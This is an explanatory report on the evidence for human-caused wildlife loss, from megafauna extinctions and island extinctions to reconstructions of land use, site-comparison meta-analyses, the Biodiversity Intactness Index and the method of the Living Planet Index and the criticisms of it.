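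The group did this for 139 living species and found declines in 91% of them. On their global trend line, numbers fell by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by about 89% since. They then fitted each species' history to temperature and rainfall, using data from before 100,000 years ago, and used the fit to predict later numbers. The predictions held until about 75,000 years ago, then became steadily too high. Of 32 models of the whole period, the best one had human arrival as its only predictor.

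The way this comparison is set up somewhat favours the human explanation. Temperature and rainfall rise and fall with each ice age, while the human term switches on once and stays on, so it would fit any lasting decline that began at about the right time. In the Americas, the decline began before the known dates of human arrival. The climate model's failure is still informative, because the same species had survived several earlier ice ages without a comparable decline. Smith's group works separately, but the studies by Sandom, Lemoine and Bergman and the review by Svenning come largely from one research group at Aarhus University in Denmark, so they should not count as four independent results.

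The field is much less settled than these studies suggest. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) classified 360 papers from 1959 to 2024. Of these, 82 named people as the main cause, 82 named climate and 71 named both, while a third gave no explicit main cause. Papers in ecology journals named people about twice as often as climate, and papers in Quaternary science journals did the reverse. Most archaeology papers named no main cause. Global studies overwhelmingly named people, whereas studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly named climate.

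The split between regional and cross-continental studies is central to the disagreement. A regional study usually has better dates, but it covers only one human arrival and one series of climate swings, often close together in time. Comparing continents separates the two, but with coarser data. *Destructive by nature* (2025) notes that two recent modelling studies, Lemoine's and one led by Mathew Stewart, reached opposite conclusions, and *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) connects the long debate with the shortage of direct extinction dates.

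Direct evidence of hunting is patchy as well. Archaeologists have found kill sites for many extinct species in Africa, Eurasia and the Americas but none in Australia. One apparent exception was a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) re-examined it and concluded that people probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

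A recent argument for climate as the cause of the extinctions comes from the Argentine Pampas. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) reports sabretooth bites on megafauna bones, argues that the cats put more pressure on these animals than people did, and attributes the cats' extinction to lost habitat and prey. Evidence from a handful of sites can show which predators ate which prey, but it does little to explain why the prey disappeared across a continent. Sabretooths had also hunted large prey through many earlier climate swings.

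People were probably the decisive cause of most of these losses. Climate may well have hastened some of them, particularly in the far north, where the evidence for its role is strongest.

### Islands

People reached different islands at very different times, which makes islands the closest thing to a repeated experiment. Svenning and colleagues date the main losses to about 7,500 years ago on Sardinia, 4,000 in the Antilles, 3,000 on New Caledonia, 1,000 on Madagascar and 600 in New Zealand. Ground sloths offer an especially useful comparison. According to Our World in Data, they disappeared from the American mainland around 11,000 years ago but survived in the West Indies until about 4,500 years ago. The end of the ice age affected both places, so climate does not easily explain a delay of more than 6,000 years.

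Moa were flightless birds found only in New Zealand, some of them enormous. Our World in Data puts human arrival there between 736 and 2,216 years ago. If moa were extinct by about 600 years ago, they survived for between about 140 and 1,600 years after people arrived. Most archaeologists now prefer an arrival date near the recent end of the range, which would mean that a small founding population eliminated every species of moa within a few generations.

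Many extinct island birds left no written record, and no one has yet found their bones. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) argues that counts of known extinctions are therefore far too low. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* (Matthews, Sayol and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people caused more than 750 unrecorded extinctions of island birds, on top of roughly 500 known ones. Such estimates have to be extrapolated. If palaeontologists have dug thoroughly on one island and found 20 extinct bird species, but have barely dug on a similar island and found three, the second island probably lost many more than three. How many more depends on how similar the two islands were.

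Matthews and colleagues also report that Hawaii has lost about 70% of its native land birds, including losses after 1500. As on the continents, the lost species were disproportionately large, and many could not fly. Other species survived in a fraction of their former range. The Cuban crocodile lived on numerous Caribbean islands before people arrived and now lives only on Cuba.

Madagascar is an exception to the pattern of large animals disappearing soon after people arrive. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) finds clear evidence of hunter-gatherers in the north more than 4,000 years ago, yet in the wetter regions large animals declined sharply only about 1,000 years ago. Some hippos and elephant birds may have disappeared from the northwest a thousand years earlier, but that is still too late for newly arrived hunters to have been the cause. Researchers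 have proposed that later changes, such as burning, forest clearance and competition from livestock, caused the losses. If so, the way people used the land mattered more than their arrival.

Nearly all studies of islands conclude that people were responsible for the losses, and this is the strongest evidence for a human cause anywhere before 1500. However, the islands are not fully independent cases, because related groups of settlers brought the same rats and dogs to much of the Pacific.

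### Other human species

Several human species were probably widespread in Africa and Eurasia 80,000 to 60,000 years ago, according to Smith and colleagues. They included the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia, and the Denisovans, who lived further east. By 20,000 years ago, only our species was left.

Neanderthals disappear from the European record around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading there. Smith's group cites an estimate that the human population of western Europe grew tenfold during the transition from Neanderthals to modern humans, so modern humans came to heavily outnumber Neanderthals. This fits competition for food and territory, but it is not evidence that modern humans killed them. Researchers have also suggested inbreeding in small, scattered groups, disease and climate swings, and the dates are too imprecise to distinguish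 between these explanations. Less is known about Denisovans, whom scientists have identified from a few bones and teeth and from DNA. Nobody knows when or where the last one died.

The best-established fact about Neanderthals and Denisovans is that they interbred with modern humans. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa generally get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in Oceania get a few per cent more from Denisovans. Both groups are extinct, but the DNA does not show how they disappeared. The 2% could come from a small population that merged into a much larger one, or from one that mostly died out after occasional mating. Other human species add little to any count of outcomes because the cases are so few and so poorly dated.

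### The weight of mammals before people spread

Our World in Data puts wild land mammals at about 120 Mt 100,000 years ago and 90 Mt by 10,000 years ago. Both numbers come from Barnosky's study, which estimated each species' population from its body weight. For large herbivores he used a published formula:

log₁₀(animals per square kilometre) = 1.01 − 0.44 × log₁₀(weight in kilograms)

For a species of one tonne, this gives about 0.5 animals per square kilometre. He then assumed that each North American species occupied 8.2% of the continent, or about 2 million square kilometres at the continent's present size. That makes a million animals with a combined weight of 1 Mt. He repeated this for every species, using a smaller area for each continent when ice covered part of the land.

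Barnosky meant the result only as an order of magnitude. He plotted the totals on graphs, and readers have taken different numbers from the graphs. Our World in Data gives 120 Mt, while *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* gives about 200 Mt.

*Underrated past herbivore densities* argues that the true figure was far higher, about 700 Mt. It assumes 10 tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre across 62 million square kilometres of open, grazed country, and 1 tonne per square kilometre across another 71 million square kilometres of poorer land. The higher density is based on examples such as East African reserves, the bison prairies and reconstructions of the Siberian mammoth steppe. At that density, the steppe alone would have held 300 Mt. Felisa Smith and colleagues had earlier estimated about 800 Mt and checked their numbers against methane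 trapped in polar ice, some of which came from the animals' digestion.

These arguments make 120 Mt look low, but 700 Mt is probably too high because, like the field densities in the dispute over today's mammals, it relies on famous reserves that don't represent a whole continent. The same article gives averages of about 7 to 8 tonnes for productive protected areas in Africa. Using 7 tonnes instead of 10 reduces the world total to about 500 Mt. Methane doesn't constrain the total very tightly either, because wetlands also emit large amounts of it.

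Bergman's group estimates that large mammals weighed either about 200 Mt or about 20,000 Mt before 100,000 years ago, depending on how they convert the effective population size from their genetic method into a head count. The lower figure uses a conversion from present-day populations, and the higher one uses historical estimates of 30 million bison and 27 million African elephants. The higher figure cannot be right, because it would put about 150 tonnes on every square kilometre of ice-free land, seven times the density of the richest savanna in the *Underrated* comparison. At 3 tonnes each, 27 million elephants would weigh 81 Mt, more than the 50 Mt that Milo's laboratory estimates for all wild land mammals in 1850, so at least one of those two historical estimates must be badly wrong.

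The fall to 90 Mt by 10,000 years ago also looks too small. Our World in Data gives a range of 25% to 50% for the loss by then. Barnosky's main calculation assumes that surviving species stayed as numerous as before, but Bergman and colleagues estimate that they declined too, and that the extinct species had made up 62% of the weight. The roughly 5 million people alive 10,000 years ago weighed 0.25 Mt in total, at 50 kilograms each, so they replaced almost none of the lost weight.

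The table compares four starting figures with the 20 Mt of wild land mammals alive today, and uses the 50 Mt estimate for 1850.

| Starting figure | Weight lost by today | Share lost | Part of the loss that came before 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 Mt (Our World in Data) | 100 Mt | 83% | 70% |
| 200 Mt (Bergman and colleagues' main estimate) | 180 Mt | 90% | 83% |
| 500 Mt (7 tonnes per square kilometre) | 480 Mt | 96% | 94% |
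| 700 Mt (*Underrated past herbivore densities*) | 680 Mt | 97% | 96% |

The highest starting figure, 700 Mt, gives nearly seven times as much lost weight as the lowest, 120 Mt, but raises the share lost only from 83% to 97%. It also places more of the loss before 1850. The starting figures mostly leave out small mammals, which today's 20 Mt includes, so the true shares are probably slightly higher. If today's total is 38 Mt, the top of its published range, the loss is 68% from 120 Mt but still 95% from 700 Mt.

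## Maps of converted land and comparisons of disturbed and undisturbed sites

People had wiped out most of the largest land mammals thousands of years before farming much of the land. Farmland has grown about fivefold since 1700 and nearly threefold since 1850, so maps of converted land mostly show later losses than fossils do.

### Reconstructing past land use

Governments' standardised reports of farm area to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) go back only to about 1960. For earlier dates, most global studies use the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which starts at 10,000 BCE. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes how HYDE 3.2 was built.

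They first estimate the total farmland in each country, using FAO statistics from 1960 onwards. For earlier years, they multiply the country's population by an assumed area of farmland per person. They project this area backwards from its known 1960 value along a curve, choosing the curve's shape for each country from whatever historical sources they can find. For example, a country estimated to have had 2 million people in 1700, with an assumed half hectare of cropland per person, is assigned 1 million hectares. If it actually had 3 million people, the same assumption would give 1.5 million hectares.

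They then distribute each country's total over a grid of cells, each about 85 square kilometres at the equator. For 2010 they follow a satellite map of land cover. For 1500 and earlier they assume people were likely to farm on good soil, near coasts and rivers, and away from steep slopes. They exclude places with an average temperature below freezing or fewer than one person per ten square kilometres. For the years in between they blend the two methods. If the blend shifts at a steady pace, the 2010 satellite map gets about two thirds of the weight in the 1850 map.

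The method is partly circular because HYDE calculates early farmland from population and places past fields near present ones. Researchers therefore cannot use it to test whether population growth drove land clearing or whether farming stayed in the same places. HYDE also applies today's climate to all 12,000 years, although the Sahara was grassland for part of that time.

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues set the first of their two error margins partly by their own judgement, at 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700 and 75% for the year 1. Even these margins may be too narrow. They estimate that grazing land covered 667 million hectares (Mha) in 1700, with a range of 507 to 820 Mha, but the previous version of HYDE gave 324 Mha, well below that range.

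According to Copernicus Land Change Lab's *Datasets*, HYDE has since 2023 included radiocarbon dates for the start of farming in Eurasia and archaeologists' estimates for the rest of the world. This independent evidence improves HYDE's dates but does not show how much land the early farmers used.

### Land use today

Modern figures are much firmer, but the percentages depend on the denominator. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) puts farmland at 48 million square kilometres, or 44% of habitable land, which implies 48 ÷ 0.44 = 109 million square kilometres of habitable land. Glaciers cover 10% of all land and deserts and other barren ground cover 14%, so the remaining 76% is habitable. Total land area is therefore 109 ÷ 0.76 = 144 million square kilometres, or 129 million without the glaciers. The same farmland is 33% of all land, 37% of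 ice-free land or 44% of habitable land.

| | Area (Mha) | Share of all land | Share of ice-free land | Share of habitable land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland (2023) | 1,600 | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Pasture and meadow (2023) | 3,200 | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| Built land (2015) | 58 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Forest (2025) | 4,140 | 29% | 32% | 38% |

The cropland and pasture figures come from FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), the built-land figure from HYDE, and the forest figure from FAO's latest global forest assessment (2025). FAO's land total is about 13,000 Mha, close to the ice-free area, so its percentages roughly match those in the ice-free column.

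People can use land without destroying its habitat. HYDE divides grazing land into pasture, where farmers have replaced the natural vegetation, and rangeland, where livestock mostly eat wild plants. Some rangeland was once forest, but about 2,145 Mha lies in places that were naturally open, and Klein Goldewijk and colleagues assume that its vegetation is still natural. Excluding this open rangeland lowers the share of land counted as converted to fields, pasture and towns from 37% to 21% of HYDE's total, which leaves out Antarctica. The lower figure is the better measure of cleared habitat, but it probably understates the displacement of wild animals. Herders on open rangeland may fence out or shoot wild grazers, and their livestock may outcompete them, without changing the vegetation much.

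Total farmland has shrunk by about 2% since 2001. Cropland grew by about 80 million hectares, while pasture fell by 150 million. Cropland expanded mostly in Africa, South America and south-eastern Asia, and shrank in several richer regions. This shift matters for wild animals because tropical regions tend to have more species, many of them with small ranges.

People cleared 10.9 Mha of forest a year between 2015 and 2025, while new growth and planting added 6.8 Mha a year, for a net loss of about 4.1 Mha a year. In this net figure, too, a new plantation can offset the loss of an old forest, although few of the old forest's animals may be able to live in the plantation. Primary forest, which shows no clear sign of human disturbance, covers at least 1,180 Mha, or about a third of the forest area that countries report.

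### Three tests of wild land

Estimates of how much of the world's land remains wild range from about 3% to more than 40%, mostly because researchers define "wild" differently.

The first test for wild land is that nobody lives there and it has no crops, grazing land or towns. *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) applies this test and finds that 19% of land was wild in 2017.

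A second approach, human footprint mapping, scores each place by adding up signs of human pressure, such as roads, buildings, farmland, population and night-time lights. Researchers treat places with low scores as relatively wild. Brooke Williams and colleagues used this method to class about 42% of land as relatively undisturbed as of 2013. A lightly populated savanna can count as relatively wild under this approach but not under the first.

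The third test is whether the original animals are still there. In 2021, Andrew Plumptre and colleagues found that only about 3% of land had lost no animal species since 1500. An uninhabited, roadless forest where poachers have killed all the elephants fails this test even though it passes the first two. Hardly anywhere in the Americas or Australia would pass if the baseline were set before humans arrived.

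The third test is the most relevant for measuring the displacement of animals, but it is the hardest to apply. Satellite images show roads, but to establish that a forest still has all its mammals, researchers have to look for them and know which ones lived there in 1500.

### Long habitation and lost wilderness

Ellis and colleagues argue that the recent loss of nature involved little untouched wilderness, although conservationists have often described it as an invasion of such land. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into hexagons of about 96 square kilometres and used HYDE to classify each one at 60 dates. By their estimate, people already lived on 72.5% of land in 10,000 BCE, including more than 90% of tropical woodland.

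Wildlands have shrunk from 27.5% to 19% of land over the past 12,000 years, a fairly small change. Far more land has gone from light use to intensive use. By 2017, 51% of land lay in map hexagons where crops, grazing land and towns covered at least a fifth of the area. Today's protected areas also have long histories of use. Only 26% of their land counts as wildland, and 31% counts as intensively used.

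The figure for early habitation depends heavily on the version of HYDE. With the previous version, wildlands covered 82% of land as late as 6000 BCE. The newer version gives a much lower percentage, mainly because it spreads sparse populations far more widely. HYDE 3.2 puts the human population of 10,000 BCE at 4.4 million, or about four people per inhabited hexagon. A hexagon counts as inhabited if its population is above zero, so a small change in how the model distributes people can change a continent's classification from wild to inhabited.

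Ellis and colleagues think the remaining errors understate how much land was inhabited. HYDE 3.2 shows nearly half of North America and Eurasia as uninhabited in 10,000 BCE, which they say conflicts with archaeological evidence. They are probably right that people lived in most of the warmer, more productive regions by then, but the 72.5% figure is much less certain.

The study also concludes that recent losses come mostly from colonisation and more intensive farming on land that earlier societies already used, and seldom from converting uninhabited land. The maps support the part about intensive farming fairly well. As evidence of a deeper connection between past land use and wildlife, the study compares land-use maps from different dates with the number of threatened vertebrate species in each place today, and finds that past maps predict this number better than the current map. But warm,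 fertile places attract people and also hold many species, so early land use could correlate with the number of species without having helped them.

People have also lived for thousands of years in landscapes that suffered heavy losses. In Australia and the Americas, most of the smaller species survived but the largest died out.

### Human use of plant growth

Measurements of land area count a hectare of wheat the same as a hectare of sparse desert grazing. The human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) instead weights land by how much grows on it. Net primary production is the carbon plants take up in a year minus what they release through respiration, and nearly all other life on land depends on it for food.

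Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Global HANPP Data*, map HANPP as a percentage of NPP₀, the growth that the natural vegetation of a place would have. The Journalist's Resource describes the measure as the sum of two parts, one for changes in land use and one for harvest:

HANPP = (NPP₀ − actual plant growth) + harvest

This equals NPP₀ minus the growth people leave behind. The table shows three invented hectares, with growth in tonnes of carbon a year.

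| | NPP₀ | Actual growth | Harvest | Left behind | HANPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former forest, unfertilised wheat | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 (75%) |
| Former forest, fertilised wheat | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 (75%) |
| Irrigated desert | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

On the first hectare, clearing the forest reduced plant growth by 3 tonnes, and the farmer harvested another 3 tonnes. Fertiliser then raised the harvest by two thirds without raising HANPP. In the desert, HANPP is negative because irrigation leaves more plant matter after harvest than used to grow there.

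Global HANPP rose from 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 1910 to 14.8 billion in 2005, or from 13% to 25% of potential growth. Over those years economic output grew 17-fold and population fourfold, so HANPP per person fell by nearly half. The example of the fertilised hectare shows how this could happen. Kastner, Matej and colleagues later reconstructed HANPP up to 2010 and found that growth in the global total slowed over the century, and that more intensive land use increasingly drove the changes. In their 2023 assessment of planetary boundaries, Katherine Richardson and colleagues put HANPP at about 30% of plant growth before industrialisation, a different baseline, so their figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 13% and 25%.

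Humans appropriate about a quarter of plant growth, but wild animals make up only about 2% of mammal weight on land. This is partly because wild mammals eat only a small part of what grows in most ecosystems. Most of the rest goes to insects and to the fungi and microbes that break down dead plants, while farmers direct much of what they take to people and livestock. HANPP also doesn't measure the effects of hunting, which can empty a forest of animals without reducing its plant growth.

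### Contractions in mammal ranges

Range maps come closer to the animals themselves. Researchers compare a species' past range with its present one in two main ways.

*Historical and projected future range sizes of the world's mammals* combines each species' habitat needs with reconstructions of vegetation and land use since 1700. It finds that mammals, birds and amphibians have lost about 18% of their natural habitat range on average. Because the study covers nearly 17,000 species, this average is a reasonable guide to how land conversion has affected a typical species. The estimate is subject to the uncertainties of the land reconstructions, and it counts suitable forest as occupied even if hunters wiped out the animals there long ago.

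The other way is to use records of the animals. In 2017 Gerardo Ceballos, Paul Ehrlich and Rodolfo Dirzo compared historical and recent ranges for 177 mammals. All 177 had lost at least 30% of their range since 1900, and more than 40% had lost over 80%. These losses are much larger than 18%, partly because they include the effects of hunting and persecution as well as habitat loss. The sample is also skewed. Most mammal species are bats or rodents, but naturalists tended to record the ranges of large, conspicuous mammals, which people hunt most and which need the most space.

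Selection is even stronger in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, which found that 77 mammals and birds had lost about 94% of their populations in a century. The study covers these species because each had fewer than 1,000 individuals left. The result shows how much a species' range usually shrinks before it nears extinction, and it is not an average for mammals.

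### Comparing disturbed and undisturbed sites

Maps cannot show what lives on converted land, so ecologists visit it. Few surveyed the site before it was disturbed, so most compare it with a similar undisturbed site nearby and treat the difference as the effect of people.

*The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest collection of such comparisons, with 3,667 from 2,133 publications. They cover 49,401 reference communities and 48,382 disturbed ones on land, in fresh water and at sea. The organisms range from microbes to mammals, and the disturbances are habitat change, pollution, hunting and other harvesting, climate change and invasive species. About a third of the publications report experiments, and the rest report field observations.

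For 1,139 of the comparisons, the number of species at each kind of site was also available. The natural logarithm of the disturbed number divided by the reference number averaged −0.181. Since e^−0.181 is 0.83, disturbed sites had about 17% fewer species (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 25%). The largest organisms lost the most, and pollution and habitat change had the strongest effects.

To measure changes in which species were present, the team took published charts that show each community as a dot, with similar communities close together, and measured the distances between dots. A disturbed community was on average about 76% further from a reference community than communities of the same kind were from each other. This shift was much clearer than the fall in species numbers, and all five types of disturbance caused it.

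Murphy and Romanuk (2013), in *A meta-analysis of declines in local species richness from human disturbances*, found a similar average loss of 18.3% in 327 comparisons. The loss was 33.2% for warm-blooded animals and 10.5% for cold-blooded animals, so the overall average understates the loss among birds and mammals. The two reviews may share some studies, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

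Over 95% of the studies in Keck's review lack measurements from before the disturbance, so some of the differences they found between sites may have existed already. For example, a farmer may have cleared the flat, fertile half of a valley and left the steep half as forest, when the two halves may always have had different species. When a study covered several levels of disturbance, Keck and colleagues compared only the lowest and the highest, so their average effect is probably larger than that of ordinary land use.

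Reference sites cause an error in the opposite direction, because many of them are already depleted. *Global impoverishment of natural vegetation revealed by dark diversity* finds that even fairly unmodified vegetation has a smaller share of its potential plant species where human activity in the surrounding region is greater. Simple species counts did not reveal this pattern, which appeared only when the plants at each site were compared with all the species in the region that could live there. For example, two meadows may each have 30 species, but one is 30% complete if 100 species could live there, and the other is 60% complete if 50 could.

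### Steady counts and the Biodiversity Intactness Index

Some studies that follow the same sites over time find no average fall in the number of species, which seems to contradict Keck's result. One reason is that doomed species can take time to die out, a delay known as extinction debt. New species often arrive before the doomed ones are gone, so the count can stay level or even rise at first.

The count can also stay level permanently. Imagine that each of the sedge deer's ten valleys has 20 bird species, of which 15 live in every valley and 5 live only in that one. The region then has 15 + 50 = 65 species. Farmers clear the valleys, the 5 local species in each die out, and the same 5 farmland species move into all ten. Each valley still has 20 species, but the region has lost 50 of its original 65 and now has only 20.

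*Widespread winners and narrow-ranged losers* (Newbold, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of replacement in local communities worldwide, with land use favouring widespread species over those with small ranges. Keck's team found a more mixed pattern, in which disturbance tended to make communities more alike across large distances, as in the ten valleys, but less alike within small areas. On average across all scales, communities became slightly less alike.

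The Biodiversity Intactness Index is meant to avoid the problem by excluding species that weren't originally there. It estimates how abundant a place's original species are, on average, compared with what they would be without human disturbance. The main estimates use data from the PREDICTS project. *The database of the PREDICTS project* describes more than 3.2 million records from over 26,000 locations, covering more than 47,000 species.

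For each type of land, researchers model how many individual organisms it has compared with undisturbed land and how similar its mix of species is, then multiply the two. If farmland has 90% as many organisms as the original forest and its mix of species is 70% similar, it scores 63%. A region that is half farmland and half undisturbed forest scores about 82%.

In 2016, Tim Newbold and colleagues estimated that the Biodiversity Intactness Index averaged about 85% globally. Later estimates from London's Natural History Museum, where the PREDICTS team works, are nearer to 75%. Much of that drop reflects changes in the models, not wildlife lost between the estimates. The index gives equal weight to beetles, plants and birds, so it is a poor guide to large animals.

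Its most serious weakness for measuring total displacement is the land it uses as a reference. In much of Europe, people have gradually degraded even the best remaining natural habitat, so land use there looks less harmful than it would compared with truly undisturbed vegetation. And since the models compare sites that exist today, a North American forest can score close to 100% even though its mastodons and ground sloths are extinct.

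## Repeated counts of wild populations since 1970

Repeated counts follow the same population over time, so they avoid the main weakness of comparing disturbed and undisturbed sites. Most global summaries of these counts start in 1970, so they miss earlier losses.

The best-known summary is the Living Planet Index (LPI), which the conservation organisation WWF conceived in 1997 and the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) now calculates. ZSL's *Living Planet Index* gives the 2026 result as an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 across 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. A WWF press release on 3BL Media, *Amid an average 73% decline in wildlife population sizes*, puts the decline at 85% in fresh water, 69% on land and 59% at sea.

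The 73% figure is the average decline across populations, not the share of wild animals that have died or the share of populations that are shrinking. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50% of the populations were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable. The average can fall steeply even when the split is nearly even because of how ZSL calculates it.

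### The calculation

*Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* (Ledger, Loh and colleagues, 2023) explains that a "population" in the index is a single species in a defined place, so it need not be a population in the biologist's sense. Two counts by the same method are enough for inclusion, and these can be counts of nests or breeding pairs instead of animals.

ZSL's researchers list every step in McRae, Marconi and colleagues (2025), *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. Leaving out the initial cleaning of the data, they do the following:

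1. Fill in the missing years of each population. With six or more counts they fit a smooth curve, and with fewer they assume a constant rate of change between counts.
2. Divide each year's number by the previous year's and take the logarithm (base 10). A doubling gives +0.30 and a halving gives −0.30. They cap any change at tenfold in a year.
3. Average these yearly logarithms across the populations of each species in a region, then across the species in each group, such as birds or fishes.
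4. Combine the groups into regions, and the regions into land, fresh water and sea, giving more weight to groups and regions with more known species. Then average land, fresh water and sea equally.
5. Turn the result back into a ratio and multiply last year's index by it, starting from 1 in 1970.

Suppose ten populations start at 100 animals each, and over ten years nine of them grow to 120 while one falls to 1. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,081. Each growing population gains 1.8% a year, a change of +0.0079 in its base-10 logarithm, and the other loses 37% a year, a change of −0.2. The average of these changes is (9 × 0.0079 − 0.2) ÷ 10 = −0.0129, or a fall of 2.9% a year. After ten years the index has fallen from 1 to about 0.74, a drop of 26%, although nine of the ten populations grew and the total number of animals rose.

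The 2026 figures combine in the same way. The freshwater, land and sea indices are at 0.15, 0.31 and 0.41 of their 1970 levels. The cube root of the product of these three numbers is 0.27, which corresponds to the overall decline of 73%. Without fresh water, the decline would be 64%.

The index is therefore a geometric mean. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* defends this kind of average as a sensitive early warning, since populations shrink before species die out. However, the collapse of one small population can outweigh growth in several large ones, whereas a measure of total weight can hide the loss of small populations behind growth in large ones.

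### Revisions between editions

The 2022 edition reported a decline of 69%, and the 2024 and 2026 editions both reported 73%. Ritchie explains that almost none of the four-point change happened in those years. Each edition recalculates the whole line from 1970 with more populations, so the matching figures for 2024 and 2026 don't show that the decline paused. Since 2024, ZSL has also left out species living outside their native range. The 2026 edition added mainly African data, with 14% more populations and 38% more species from that continent.

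*LPR 2024 Technical Supplement* (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024) gives 95% confidence limits of 67% and 78% for the 2024 figure. ZSL calculates these limits by repeatedly drawing random samples of the species in the database, so they show how much the result depends on which of those species are included. They don't show whether the database resembles the world's vertebrates or whether the method is sound.

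### Weights for species-rich regions

The estimated decline depends heavily on weighting. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports a decline from 1970 to 2012 of 58% with weights and 20% without. In the Palearctic (roughly Europe, northern Asia and North Africa), it reports a fall of 30% with weights and a rise of 38% without.

The argument for weighting is that the records cover some regions and groups of animals far better than others. At the time, the database covered 492 of the 725 bird species in the Nearctic (most of North America), but only 18 of the 2,480 reptile and amphibian species in sub-Saharan Africa. An unweighted average mostly reflects well-studied northern birds and mammals, many of whose populations have been growing.

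However, weighting gives a lot of influence to very little data. Each of those 18 African species represents about 138 species, while each North American bird represents 1.5. The weights correct a bias if the 18 are typical, but magnify one if researchers chose to study them because they were at risk.

McRae and colleagues partly tested this in their 2017 paper. When they removed every group for which they had data on less than 1% of known species, the weighted index fell slightly further, though not significantly. The groups with the least coverage were therefore not producing the decline in the index. The test does not show whether the remaining tropical records are typical, but some form of weighting still seems better than letting the best-studied animals represent all the others.

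Canada's records are much more complete. The Government of Canada's *Canadian species index* gives every species equal weight, so one species that doubles offsets another that halves. *Population declines among Canadian vertebrates*, which covers more than half of the country's native vertebrate species, found an average decline of 10% between 1970 and 2014. This is weak evidence about the tropics, but it suggests that the global figure is a poor guide to any particular country.

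### A small number of extreme declines

In the ten-population example, one population causes the entire fall. *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same effect in an earlier version of the database, with 14,700 populations. Removing the 354 populations that had declined most (2.4%) changed an average decline of more than 50% to slight growth.

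This test is one-sided, since removing the worst cases will improve any average. Removing the 2.4% of populations that had grown most deepened the decline to 71%. When Deinet and colleagues removed both extremes from the 2024 data, taking out the most extreme 2.5% or 5% made little difference, but taking out 10% reduced the decline from 73% to 61%.

Leung's group also fitted a statistical model that separates extreme trends from typical ones within each of the index's 57 combinations of habitat, region and animal group. About 1% of populations fell into clusters of extreme decline and 0.4% into clusters of extreme growth. The other 98.6% had no average trend, with an estimated loss of 1.7% over 50 years. Robin Freeman, who helps run the index at ZSL, co-wrote the paper.

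A 61% decline after trimming is hard to reconcile with almost no decline in the model. The most likely explanation is that the model accounts for how short and erratic each record is, whereas trimming keeps most of the short records and their usual influence. The extreme trends were mainly in short records. Excluding records with fewer than ten counts removed all but two of the extreme clusters, but also 52% of the data.

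Although there was no overall trend, typical populations were clearly declining in three of the 57 combinations, all in the Indo-Pacific: land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals. Seven more combinations had strong but less certain declines, four of them in reptiles or amphibians. These ten combinations contained about 20% of the populations but 61% of the strong declines. Typical populations were clearly growing in seven others, six of them in temperate regions.

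### Short records, zeros and one population of vipers

*Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) argues that several steps in the index's computer code exaggerate the decline.

The first problem is records with only two counts. Suppose a pond always has three frogs, but surveyors sometimes miscount them. One pair of surveys finds 3 and then 5, and another finds 3 and then 1. Both second counts are off by two frogs, but the ratios of the second count to the first are 1.67 and 0.33. Their geometric mean is about 0.75, so a stable population appears to have lost a quarter of its frogs. Smoothing reduces such errors in longer records, but the LPI does not smooth records with fewer than six counts. Removing the two-count records reduced the estimated global decline by about 14 percentage points.

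This problem resembles an earlier criticism that Toszogyova and colleagues reject. In 2021 Falko Buschke and colleagues simulated populations that gained or lost animals at random, with equal probability, and found that the index fell even though the average population size stayed the same. Toszogyova's group replied that the index should fall in this case. If half of a set of populations go from 100 to 150 and the other half go from 100 to 50, the total is unchanged but the index drops to 0.87. If the drifting continues, more and more populations become rare, and eventually all of them die out. When populations instead fluctuate around a steady level, or when doublings are as common as halvings, the index stays level.

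Real drift of that kind leaves many populations worse off, whereas counting errors don't affect the frogs themselves. Toszogyova's group does not dispute another of Buschke's findings, that the curve-fitting is inaccurate at the ends of fluctuating records and creates a false decline of about 10%.

The second problem is zeros, which have no logarithm. When a record contains one, ZSL adds 1% of the population's average to every count. If the average is 100, a drop from 100 to 0 becomes a drop from 101 to 1, a fall of 99%. Adding 10% instead would make it a drop from 110 to 10, a fall of 91%. The choice is arbitrary, and it matters more because more records end with a zero than begin with one, since researchers rarely start monitoring a species where there are none. Removing all zeros reduced the decline from 67% to 48%.

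The third problem is that a few early records can affect every later year, because each year's index is a multiple of the last. From 1974 to 1977, the only record for all land reptiles and amphibians in the Palearctic came from one declining population of common vipers. The weights gave reptiles and amphibians nearly a third of the region's index. Removing the four viper counts changed the region's final index from 17% below its 1970 level to 72% above it.

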